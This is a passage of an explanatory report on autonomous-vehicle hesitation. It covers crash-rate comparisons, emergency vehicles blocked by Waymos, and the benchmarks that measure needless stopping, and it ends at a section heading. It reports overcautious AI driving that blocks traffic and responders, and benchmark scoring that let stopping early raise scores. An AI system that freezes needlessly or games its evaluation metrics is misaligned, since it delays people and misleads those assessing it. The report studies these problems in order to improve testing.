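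These figures don't show whether self-driving vehicles cause collisions by stopping where nobody expects it, because they include neither mileage nor a comparison with human drivers. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a companion presentation on the same crashes, states that the figures support no safety claims. Also, if a fleet almost never runs into anyone, nearly all of its rear-end crashes will be ones in which somebody else hit its car, even if its cars are hit less often than those of human drivers.

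*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Self-driving companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, whereas human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the description of each crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They also kept doubtful cases.

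| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Rear-end, vehicle behind hits it | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

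The results give no sign that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit human-driven ones. In the rear-end rows, which cover two-vehicle crashes, other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile, although the interval for the ratio of the two rates just includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars were hit from behind in 13 crashes and hit the vehicle ahead in 2, a gap that is mainly due to how rarely they hit the vehicle ahead.

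The result may vary by city. ScienceBlog reported that Waymo's own study of 56.7 million miles found a slight increase in other vehicles hitting Waymos from behind in Phoenix.

#### What "stopped" includes

Even a higher rate would not show that hesitation was the cause. In a third report on Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo in Phoenix was stopped in a queue at a red light, as any driver would have been, when the car behind rolled into it. The Waymo waiting to turn left also had a good reason to stop, since it had to yield to oncoming traffic. Of the three crashes, only the one in Austin could involve hesitation, and only if a competent driver would have kept going despite the possible emergency vehicle.

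Wiacek's categories sort stops by cause (red lights, stop signs, traffic jams and yielding), but not by whether they were necessary. Alam and Zhang's largest category, 266 rear-end crashes (27.4%) in which the self-driving vehicle had stopped, has the same problem. To measure the effect of hesitation, researchers would have to judge whether each stop was needed and compare the needless stops that led to a crash with the many that did not.

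Red light cameras provide indirect evidence that unexpected stops can cause rear-end crashes. The cameras reduce dangerous side-on collisions but are associated with more rear-end ones, because human drivers brake suddenly, as IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) explains. The additional crashes are less severe, and automatic emergency braking in the following cars prevents some of them. Overcautious self-driving cars could have a similar effect, which should also shrink as more of the cars behind them brake automatically.

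### Impact energy

The main reply to the argument is that stopping makes most collisions less violent. When two vehicles of mass m_1 and m_2 collide at closing speed v and stay together, the energy that goes into damage is:

E = ½ × (m_1 m_2 / (m_1 + m_2)) × v²

When two cars going 30 mph collide head-on, their closing speed is 60 mph. If one has stopped before the impact, the closing speed is 30 mph and the collision energy falls to a quarter. A stopped car also cannot run into a pedestrian.

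Stopping can increase the closing speed between a vehicle and the one behind it. When two cars travel one behind the other at 30 mph, their closing speed is zero, but it rises to 30 mph if the first car stops and the second driver does not react. At a junction, though, many of the cars behind are slow or have only just started moving, so the closing speed is often lower.

Teoh and colleagues' data fit this account. Across all the companies they studied, only 14% of crashes in which the self-driving vehicle was stopped were serious enough that they might have been reported to police, compared with 43% when the vehicle was travelling at 11 to 24 mph. Part of this difference may come from the kinds of crashes that happen to stationary cars, such as a slow bump from a reversing car.

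#### Stops on rail tracks

Stopping is a bad default on rail tracks because a train may be unable to stop in time. A car's collision with a train also involves about twice as much energy as a collision between two equal cars at the same closing speed, because a train is so much heavier.

On January 7, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove onto the light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* reports that after the passenger got out, the car continued along the tracks near another train. There was no collision or injury.

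On March 7, another Waymo stopped at a railroad crossing just short of an oncoming train, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After Heart-Stopping Texas Train Near-Miss* quotes the company's response to a video from central Texas, which may show the same event. Waymo said its vehicles had stayed at a distance from the tracks, but acknowledged the concern about stopping beyond the crossing gate. It temporarily restricted its use of similar crossings.

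On November 17, a Waymo became stuck on trolley tracks in downtown San Diego with the gates down and the warning lights flashing. It reversed through a gate arm to get clear, and no train hit it. These details come from The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, which relies on press reports. Breaking the gate was a much smaller error than staying on the tracks would have been. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, covered the incident for the local public broadcaster and reported that transportation officials wanted more local control over how self-driving vehicles operate.

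### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The injury record of Waymo's large driverless fleet suggests that hesitation does not cause many serious crashes. Through June 2026, the fleet had 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes over 271.3 million miles. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less common.

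Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact and anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. For the human rate, it uses police reports from the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate because, by a federal estimate, police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag opened were 82% less common, and Waymo did not adjust those figures for unreported crashes.

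Teoh and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, finding 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes overall. Both comparisons have two limitations. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that IIHS examined were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that having a lower crash rate than this average does not by itself make a service "safe".

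The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes than for crashes between vehicles at intersections:

| Injury crashes | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. Waymo's 88 rear-end crashes include both those in which the Waymo hit another vehicle and those in which it was hit. Human drivers are the ones hit in about half of such crashes, so that would be roughly 85 of the 169 expected for them. If the Waymo was hit 13 times for every 2 times it hit another vehicle, as in the IIHS data, it was hit in about 76 of the 88, only 10% below the human figure.

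This estimate is rough because the IIHS data end in 2024 and include many crashes without injuries. It suggests that most of the rear-end benefit comes from self-driving vehicles hitting others from behind less often. That could mean hesitation causes few additional crashes, or that needless stops cancel out some other benefit, such as smoother braking.

Even so, the reply is strong. Whatever harm hesitation does through collisions, it is small compared with the crashes that Waymo's cars avoid.

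#### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo points out that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its cars that has stopped unexpectedly. The figures exclude crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data on human drivers also exclude vehicles that were not touched. If a driver swerves around a stationary Waymo and hits a cyclist, the comparison with human drivers does not count that crash.

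It also does not measure delay, which partly supports the premise that people count stops without a crash as successes. Companies may investigate these stops internally, but a reader who judges the service by its injury rate would never learn about them.

### Fire engines and ambulances

Most public evidence on blocked emergency vehicles comes from their crews. The following cases are from Mission Local (2023), SFCTA, The Austin Chronicle and Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

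| Date | What the Waymo vehicles did | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5, 2023 | Blocked a San Francisco fire engine in its station during an urgent call | Over 2 minutes | Mission Local |
| June 7, 2023 | Blocked the same engine in its station | Over 8 minutes | Mission Local |
| December 20, 2025 | Delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout | 40 minutes | SFCTA |
| March 1, 2026 | Blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin | Not given; the ambulance took another route | The Austin Chronicle |
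| March 1, 2026 | Held up ambulances at an intersection near the same shooting | "Several minutes" | The Austin Chronicle |
| Late May 2026 | Partly blocked fire trucks on their way to an apartment fire in Dallas | Not given | Claims Journal |

A blockage can also tie up crews elsewhere. When robotaxis twice blocked firehouse driveways in 2023, another San Francisco station had to send an ambulance instead, according to Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*.

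The second blockage in Austin was the more serious failure. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and four or five Waymos stopped in it at an intersection. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave them on while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

A police lieutenant told the city council's committees that self-driving vehicles follow traffic signals more reliably than they follow officers' directions. That alone does not explain the stop, because the cars also did not move when their light was green. They may have detected the emergency scene and waited as a precaution.

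City officials said the first Austin blockage did not affect patient care. The head of the county's emergency medical service told CBS News crews reached the scene within 57 seconds. The officials' assessment did not cover the ambulances that backed up at the intersection.

#### How common these cases are

By August 2023, San Francisco had received almost 600 reports of unexpected stops by driverless vehicles. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) calls this "likely a fraction" of the true number. Not all of these stops affected emergency crews. *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (Kerr, 2023) reports that the fire department had tracked 55 incidents of its own in six months.

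In July 2026, Elias said the department held 31 internal reports but did not give the period they covered, so the two figures do not show a decline. Austin's public dashboard lists 248 incidents since 2023. These include collisions and near misses, and the city does not verify them independently.

None of these counts shows whether self-driving vehicles block emergency crews more often per mile than human drivers do. How long each blockage lasts may matter more. A firefighter can usually get a human driver to move by shouting, but in both Mission Local cases the crew had to wait while a Waymo employee tried to get the car moving.

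NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles on July 8 about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The agency gave no counts and named no company. It classified the problem as a functional insufficiency, a safety-engineering term for a system that performs inadequately even though nothing in it is broken. It also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

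California has since decided to fine robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Of the delays in the table with a measured length, only the 40-minute one would exceed that limit. San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan has proposed a fee whenever a self-driving vehicle impedes an emergency response, which could also cover shorter delays, such as an engine being unable to leave its station for eight minutes.

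## Testing for hesitation and unfamiliar scenes before deployment

Developers could find many of these failures before a car carries passengers, but only if their tests allow the car to get stuck and measure how much time it loses.

### Open-loop testing

In an open-loop test, the software receives recorded sensor data and plans a path, and the tester compares that path with what the human driver did next. The usual measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions p_t and the recorded positions r_t over T time steps:

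ADE = (1/T) Σ_t ‖p_t − r_t‖

In a test on recorded driving, the next frame comes from the recording whatever the software plans. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, then accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, and each plan covers four seconds. A planner that always stays put makes no error for the first 26 seconds. Its error, averaged over each plan, then rises to 4 metres by the time the driver sets off, but the mean over the 30 seconds is only 13 centimetres. Once the recorded car is moving, a planner that has learned to continue the car's current motion will plan to keep moving. The test therefore records only a brief error for this planner, although on a real road it might never leave the junction.

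*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no correlation between displacement error, which measures how far a planned path is from the recorded one, and results in simulations where the car controls its own movement. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) examined Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Removing the influence of that reasoning reduced the model's error against recordings by 3.3%, but in simulation the car passed 243 of 300 scenes instead of 252, and the collisions it caused rose from 13 to 21.

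### Closed-loop testing

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what happens next. The simulator moves the car according to the driving software's plan, calculates what the sensors would detect from the new position and feeds this back to the software, often 10 or 20 times a second. If the car fails to start, it stays where it is while simulated time passes.

CARLA simulates driving in artificial towns. Newer simulators, such as AlpaSim and HUGSIM, rebuild real streets from recordings, so the car can leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images. In November 2026, *Lao Siji* (2026) used both newer simulators to test openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In its AlpaSim runs, the other road users repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the tested car did. They would not queue behind a stalled car or wait for it to take its turn, so such a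 test cannot reproduce a deadlock or measure the delay to other people.

Whether a test detects hesitation also depends on its pass criteria. In the AlpaSim test of Alpamayo 1.5, the car passed a 10-second run if it stayed on the road and caused no front or side collision. By that rule alone, a car that braked to a halt for no reason would usually pass. The test also measured how far the car departed from the recorded path, which would expose some of these stops.

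### Standing still in NAVSIM

NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, lies between the two kinds of test. The software plans four seconds of driving from a real recording, and a simulator carries out the plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes NAVSIM's first version as open-loop because the software plans only once and the scene does not react.

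*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for its main score, PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

NC falls to zero if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. TTC measures the time to a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance that a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene could safely have covered.

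A car that stands still when it could have gone gets zero for progress but can still score 7/12, or 58%, with full marks for everything else.

The second version adds checks on driving direction (DDC), traffic lights (TLC) and lane keeping (LK), and splits comfort into two parts (HC and EC):

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

The stationary car now gets up to 11/16, or 69%. In the harder two-stage test, the software must also plan from generated variations of the scene, in which the car is shifted or turned. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes these variations as forcing the model to generalize beyond its training distribution. The final score is the first-stage result multiplied by a weighted average of the second-stage results, with more weight on starting points close to where the first plan ended (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). A car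 that stood still in every stage could therefore get 0.69 × 0.69, or about 47%. This penalizes not moving more clearly, but because each plan covers only four seconds, the test still cannot distinguish a short delay from one that lasts four minutes.

### Equal scores in the CARLA Leaderboard

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in which the software drives whole routes through simulated towns. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the score for a route as:

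driving score = R × P, with P = 1 / (1 + Σ_j c_j n_j)

R is the percentage of the route completed, n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is the penalty for that type. The penalty is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. Other rules address hesitation. A run ends if the car takes no action for 180 seconds. If a situation blocks the car for four minutes, the simulator clears the way and applies a penalty of 0.4. Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic adds a penalty of up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route.

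Suppose car A spends four minutes at a blocked junction, edging forward often enough that the 180-second rule does not end its run. Car B stops at a red light but drives off before it turns green. Both finish the route without further penalties, so each scores 100 / 1.4, or 71.4. A third car that drove perfectly for 71.4% of the route and then froze would get the same score.

Two real models received nearly the same score under version 1.0 for different reasons. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) ran four open end-to-end systems on 36 routes. MILE scored 19.3 and LMDrive scored 19.5. MILE completed 91% of the distance, but its infractions cut its score to about a fifth. LMDrive had the mildest infraction penalty of the four but completed only 24% of the distance, with 17 blockages and 18 departures from the route.

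Older versions of CARLA's scoring formula multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction, as *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* shows. Suppose a car runs one red light in every tenth of the route, at a factor of 0.7 each time. If it stops for good after 30% of the route, it scores 30 × 0.7³, or 10.3. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8. Competitors noticed that stopping early could raise their scores, so CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. Under the new formula, the same car scores 13.6 if it stops and 20 if it finishes.

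### Bench2Drive and the comfort of standing still

Bench2Drive, also built on CARLA, has 220 short routes, each designed around one difficult situation. It reports the driving score and a success rate, which is the share of routes the car completes in time without an infraction. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes another measure, efficiency, which compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 checkpoints along the route. Efficiency does not count towards the driving score. A car that matched the traffic at 19 checkpoints and crawled at the other would still have an efficiency of about 95%.

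Bench2Drive's comfort measure favoured hesitation. It cut each route into one-second pieces and calculated the share in which acceleration and turning stayed within limits. A stationary car always meets those limits, but errors in the code made most actual driving fail them. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort scores and time spent standing still. They corrected the code and divided routes by distance instead of time, which reduced the correlation to 0.06.

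| Model | Driving score | Success rate | Time stationary | Original comfort | Corrected comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite* | 96.6 | 91.2% | 20.4% | 22.8 | 35.8 |
| TFv6 | 94.5 | 85.9% | 19.8% | 19.6 | 29.2 |
| SimLingo | 87.7 | 71.2% | 32.2% | 31.7 | 25.9 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.2 | 70.0% | 7.1% | 7.8 | 50.3 |
| CaRL* | 81.8 | 57.3% | 24.8% | 22.8 | 71.8 |
| Orion | 75.3 | 51.1% | 23.1% | 14.8 | 76.0 |
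| VAD | 46.2 | 17.9% | 47.6% | 46.0 | 37.2 |
| UniAD | 37.6 | 11.0% | 45.7% | 39.3 | 72.9 |

*These models receive privileged information from the simulator.

VAD and UniAD were stationary for nearly half the time and had the two highest original comfort scores. However, stationary time does not measure hesitation, because it includes waiting at red lights. PDM-Lite had the highest success rate and was stationary for a fifth of the time. SparseDriveV2 was stationary for only 7% of the time, which could mean that it hesitates less than the others or that it sometimes goes when it should wait.

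Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often overrode a model's steering and aimed the car at the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 without this override. A dummy car that used no sensor data and drove at a constant speed scored 48.6 under the standard controller. A middling score on that subset is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret the scene.

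### Human ratings of rare scenes

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo released *WOD-E2E*, a set of 4,021 clips of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, including uniformed people directing traffic. Because several responses to a scene may be reasonable, trained raters chose three possible five-second paths for each rated clip and scored them out of 10. They took off two points if a path was unsafe, illegal or too late in responding, and one point each for needless braking and for inefficiency, which includes hesitation. A path that brakes needlessly and hesitates can therefore get 8, the same as one that breaks a traffic law, although raters may deduct more for combined faults.

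The software's plan then gets a rater feedback score. For each rated path, with rating s, the calculation is:

score = s × 0.1^max(max(Δ_lng/τ_lng, Δ_lat/τ_lat) − 1, 0)

Δ_lng and Δ_lat are the plan's distances from the rated path along and across the direction of travel, and τ_lng and τ_lat are the corresponding permitted distances. The result is based on the best match among the three paths, averaged over the positions after three and five seconds, and cannot fall below 4.

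The penalty for hesitating depends heavily on which alternative paths the raters chose. Suppose the car is standing at a junction and the best path accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared. After three seconds, that path has covered 6.75 metres. A plan to stay put differs from it by far more than the permitted 2 metres, so it scores 4. If the raters had also included staying put as one of their three paths and given it 9, because hesitation was its only fault, the same plan would score 9.

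The best published result on the hidden test set by late October 2026 was 8.135, for a modified Alpamayo 1.5, ahead of 8.079 for a model called DriveMA-4B. This is a small improvement over the best result that Xu and colleagues described in 2025, which was 7.986. Because the test covers five seconds of planned driving, it does not measure how long a hesitating car would have remained stopped.

### Tests that change the scene

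To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, testers have to compare how a vehicle drives in familiar scenes and in altered ones. Fail2Drive uses paired routes for this, and CARNOVEL uses unusual road shapes.

Some datasets reserve whole cities for testing, such as Waymo's, in which several of the anonymized cities appear only in the test set. However, the final score is an average over eleven kinds of situation, so it does not isolate the drop caused by a new city. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) adds rare scenes from Germany and checks whether a model's planned path agrees with its written reasoning. As the title indicates, the two often disagree. A car that correctly concludes the way is clear but still waits would be an example of this mismatch.

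Other tests alter signals or add unusual road users. In one CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 situation, the simulator sends cross traffic through a junction while the tested car has a green light. This situation occurred 112 times in the 36-route set. InterFuser and Transfuser each crashed four times, MILE eight times and LMDrive never, but LMDrive completed so little of its routes that it may seldom have reached the junctions. In another situation, a cyclist rides across the road at a junction exit at 10 metres per second. In a different set with 62 such cases, MILE crashed in 18, Transfuser in three, and InterFuser and LMDrive in none. The results do not show which crashes a better driver could have avoided, and none of the Leaderboard's ten special situations involves a dark signal or a traffic officer.

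An unintended mismatch between training and testing provides a clean measurement of how much unfamiliar input lowers a driving model's score. UniAD and VAD learned to drive with a navigation point about 5 metres ahead of the car, but Bench2Drive placed it a median of 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 metres for VAD. At a junction, the car could receive the command to turn right too early, begin the turn and then receive the command to go straight, a sequence absent from its training. On the ten-route subset, VAD scored 59.3 with the familiar spacing and 52.5 with the unfamiliar spacing, while UniAD scored 26.1 and 19.8 respectively. The drop is nearly the same in points, but it is 12% of VAD's score and 24% of UniAD's, so testers should report both scores and not just the difference.

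### The University of Michigan test of Autoware

Researchers at the University of Michigan gave the open-source system Autoware.Universe the equivalent of a driving test. The 14 scenarios in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cover 71.5% of the crash types found in comparable urban driving. The researchers used human driving data to choose 723 cases of varying difficulty, left out those with unavoidable collisions, and ran each case three times. The system failed a whole scenario if it had a single collision.

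Autoware passed six scenarios, including stopping at red lights and turning left across traffic. It passed 499 of the individual cases, or 69%. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a marked crossing, but in only 7 of the 33 cases where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that the system failed to recognize the pedestrian's intention in the second scenario. The cases were not matched for difficulty, so the gap may not be due only to the missing crossing.

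Autoware passed the left-turn scenario by completing all 53 cases without a collision, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. In the project's later test of 273 unprotected left turns, there were seven collisions. At that rate, and with equally difficult cases, a car would complete 53 turns without a collision about a quarter of the time.

The second part of the test estimated a crash rate from about 3,500 simulated laps. Because crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, the simulator made other drivers behave dangerously more often and then corrected for this:

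crash probability ≈ (1/n) Σ_i crash_i × P(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here crash_i is 1 if lap i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, P(x_i) is the probability of that lap's traffic in reality, and q(x_i) is its probability in the test. If a driver runs a red light in one lap out of 10,000 in reality but in one out of 100 in the test, a resulting crash counts as one hundredth of a crash. The estimate was 0.00301 crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for an average human driver.

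The laps also produced two kinds of hesitation. At one intersection, Autoware had a green light for its left turn but stopped and blocked the traffic behind it. It predicted that a car on the cross street would drive through, because its prediction software did not account for that car's red light. In a small roundabout, another car encroached slightly on Autoware's path as it entered. Autoware planned a new path to keep its distance, but an error then left it stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the error after the researchers reported it.

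Neither kind of stop counts as a crash, and Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the car got stuck from their estimate. That is reasonable for a crash rate, but it means that failing to finish a lap does not worsen the headline figure.

Autoware's estimated crash rate in the test is equivalent to about 3,000 crashes of all kinds per million miles. On public roads, Waymo's cars had 1.28 per million miles, counting only crashes that people might report to police. The definitions differ, but not nearly enough to explain that gap, so the test does not show that commercial robotaxis are 1,000 times worse than people. The researchers gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so the test did not measure its perception. It is still useful to commercial fleets because it shows that a planner with perfect information about where everyone is can crash often and stop needlessly at a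 green light. On a test track, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases it received, but ten is too few to establish much.

### Critical-scenario tests

In a critical-scenario test, the tester looks for the point at which a self-driving car should switch from waiting to going. Suppose the car is at a yield sign and needs 6 seconds to clear the junction, and traffic on the main road travels at 30 mph. An approaching car covers about 80 metres in that time, so the tester places it slightly nearer or farther away than that. A reckless system goes when the approaching car is 75 metres away, and a hesitant one still waits when it is 100 metres away.

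The method also accounts for how hard the tested car can brake and accelerate, so that every case has a safe solution and any crash is avoidable. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) used it to find accidents, software failures and traffic violations in four open systems: Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. The paper treats overcautious behaviour as a minor defect, though one that can cause congestion.

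The 2025 study by Li and colleagues applied the method to the four end-to-end systems. Three of them failed to change lanes even when it was safe, as did only Autoware among the four older systems. At yield signs, none of the end-to-end systems could reliably wait in a safe place, while three of the older ones could. One rule forbids stopping inside the area where paths cross, so the test counted a car that entered and then froze as unsafe.

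Even this method can make a bad policy look good. InterFuser and MILE mostly crossed safely when a light turned yellow, but when Li and colleagues tested them with a steady red light, both drove through it. They had passed the yellow-light test because they ignored red lights and going was the right choice in most of the test cases. Transfuser looked overcautious because it always stopped when the light turned yellow, but stopping was correct because its top speed of 4 metres per second was too slow to cross in time.

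Passing the hardest case does not guarantee that a system can handle easier ones, so testers cannot safely use that shortcut in the method. Each of the four end-to-end systems, in at least one setting, failed a case that was easier than one it had passed. Repeating a test could also change the result. In one merging case, five runs of InterFuser produced four different outcomes: a safe wait, a safe merge and two kinds of collision.

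### A set of measures for hesitation

The tests above contain most of what a tester would need to measure hesitation directly, but it is spread across different benchmarks. The following set draws on those measures and on the failures seen on public roads, and is not an established standard.

| Measure | Definition | Existing basis |
|---|---|---|
| Excess delay | Time to cross minus a competent driver's time in the same scene, with negative values set to zero | NAVSIM's progress score |
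| Missed safe gaps | Share of safe gaps that the car does not use | Critical-scenario tests |
| Time stopped inside the junction | Seconds at a standstill where paths cross | The rule against stopping there in critical-scenario tests |
| False starts | Times the car moves off before it is safe or permitted, per 100 crossings | Checks for red-light and priority violations |
| Help requests | Requests per 100 crossings, and the time spent waiting for answers | Operators' remote-assistance records |

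In the CARLA example, Car A would have an excess delay of nearly four minutes and no false starts, while Car B would have one false start and no excess delay. Combining the five measures into a single score would hide this difference again, so testers should report them separately, next to the crash results. Otherwise, a developer could eliminate delay by making the car go every time.

An average delay can hide the worst cases. If a car crosses 99 junctions without excess delay and stands at another for ten minutes, its average excess delay is only 6 seconds. Testers should also report the longest delays. If a car is still stuck when the test ends, they should record its delay as at least the time it has already waited, instead of discarding the run.

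The competent driver is the weakest part of the set, because people accept different gaps in traffic, some of which leave very little margin. Testers could have several drivers cross the same simulated junction and use the range of their times, but they would have to decide on the safety margin beforehand. Creeping forward for a better view should not count as a false start if the car stays out of other people's paths.

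Help requests need a separate test in which many cars send them at once and the answers come late, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

### Surprises that nobody imagined

The main objection to all such tests is that designers can include only the situations they think of, so a car may pass every planned scenario and still fail in one that nobody anticipated.

One approach is to cover the possible scenes systematically. *Guidelines for evaluation of complex multi agent test scenarios* (Garcia Guerra and Teng, 2023) breaks scenes down into elements that testers can combine, such as traffic lights, work zones, visibility and people directing traffic. It was written for Singapore, where most official test scenarios had involved at most one other road user. Ten elements with three settings each give 59,049 scenes, before varying speeds or distances. Crash statistics can help testers choose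 among these scenes, but they are a poor guide to hesitation, because a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes usually leaves no crash record.

Random traffic answers the objection better than a longer list of tests. The roundabout fault at Michigan appeared because simulated cars kept meeting in slightly different positions, although nobody had designed a test for it. But a simulator can produce only combinations of what its designers included. If it contains no traffic officers, running more laps will not show how the car responds to one.

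The safety standard ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), addresses hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken. It requires developers to identify conditions that could trigger such hazards and to search for dangerous scenarios they do not yet know about, though it cannot guarantee that they will find them. Liu and colleagues argue that the standard concentrates on the vehicle and neglects the vehicle's effects on surrounding traffic. Garcia Guerra and Teng describe its purpose as protecting people from harm, so a needless wait that only delays other drivers could easily fall outside that purpose.

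In shadow driving, new software runs in the background of a car that a person or an older system is driving on real roads. The new software receives the live sensor data and makes its own plans, but it does not control the car. Engineers then examine the moments when its plan differed from what the car did. This can reveal scenes nobody would have thought to simulate, but because the testing is open-loop, it cannot show how long the new software would have waited at a green light. To learn more, engineers can rebuild the scene in a closed-loop simulator and let the new software drive from the moment of disagreement.

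These replies reduce the problem without removing it, and no one can prove that a set of tests contains every surprise. But testers' failure to imagine a situation only partly explains the failures on public roads. The Singapore list included human-directed traffic in 2023, and Waymo's own dataset included it in 2025, yet Waymo had to recall its software over police hand signals in November 2026. Testers knew the category, but to catch that failure, a test also had to hide the officer from the car's view.

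## Disengagement reports and the measures that replaced them

California's disengagement reports counted how often test vehicles switched from automated to manual driving each year. For more than a decade, they were the best-known public record of how self-driving cars failed on real roads. Claims Journal (2020) described them as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public, although companies that filed the reports questioned their value. California dropped the count in April 2026 and now collects other measures. Both the old count and the new measures could easily miss a car that waits several minutes at a junction and then drives on.

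### The former disengagement report

Every company with a permit to test self-driving vehicles in California had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a disengagement report by January 1 each year for the 12 months to November 30. The report covered testing with and without a driver, but not driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial operation.

Under the former definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement was a switch out of automated mode because of a detected failure, or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. For driverless cars, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. By this wording, a test driver's takeover to park at the depot was not a reportable disengagement.

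For each disengagement, the company gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road, who or what initiated the switch, and a description of the cause. It also listed how many miles each vehicle had driven in automated mode. Journalists and campaigners turned these figures into a ranking:

miles per disengagement = miles in automated mode / reported disengagements

Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles from December 2024 to November 2025, the last published year, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The table's figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release critical of Nuro by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which took them from the DMV's data.

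| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's lead over Waymo is too large to be explained by chance alone. If disengagements are independent, Zoox's 20 are consistent with a true average of one per 39,000 to 99,000 miles, and Waymo's 174 with one per 17,000 to 22,000. But this does not show that Zoox had better software. The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

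### How a ranking can reverse

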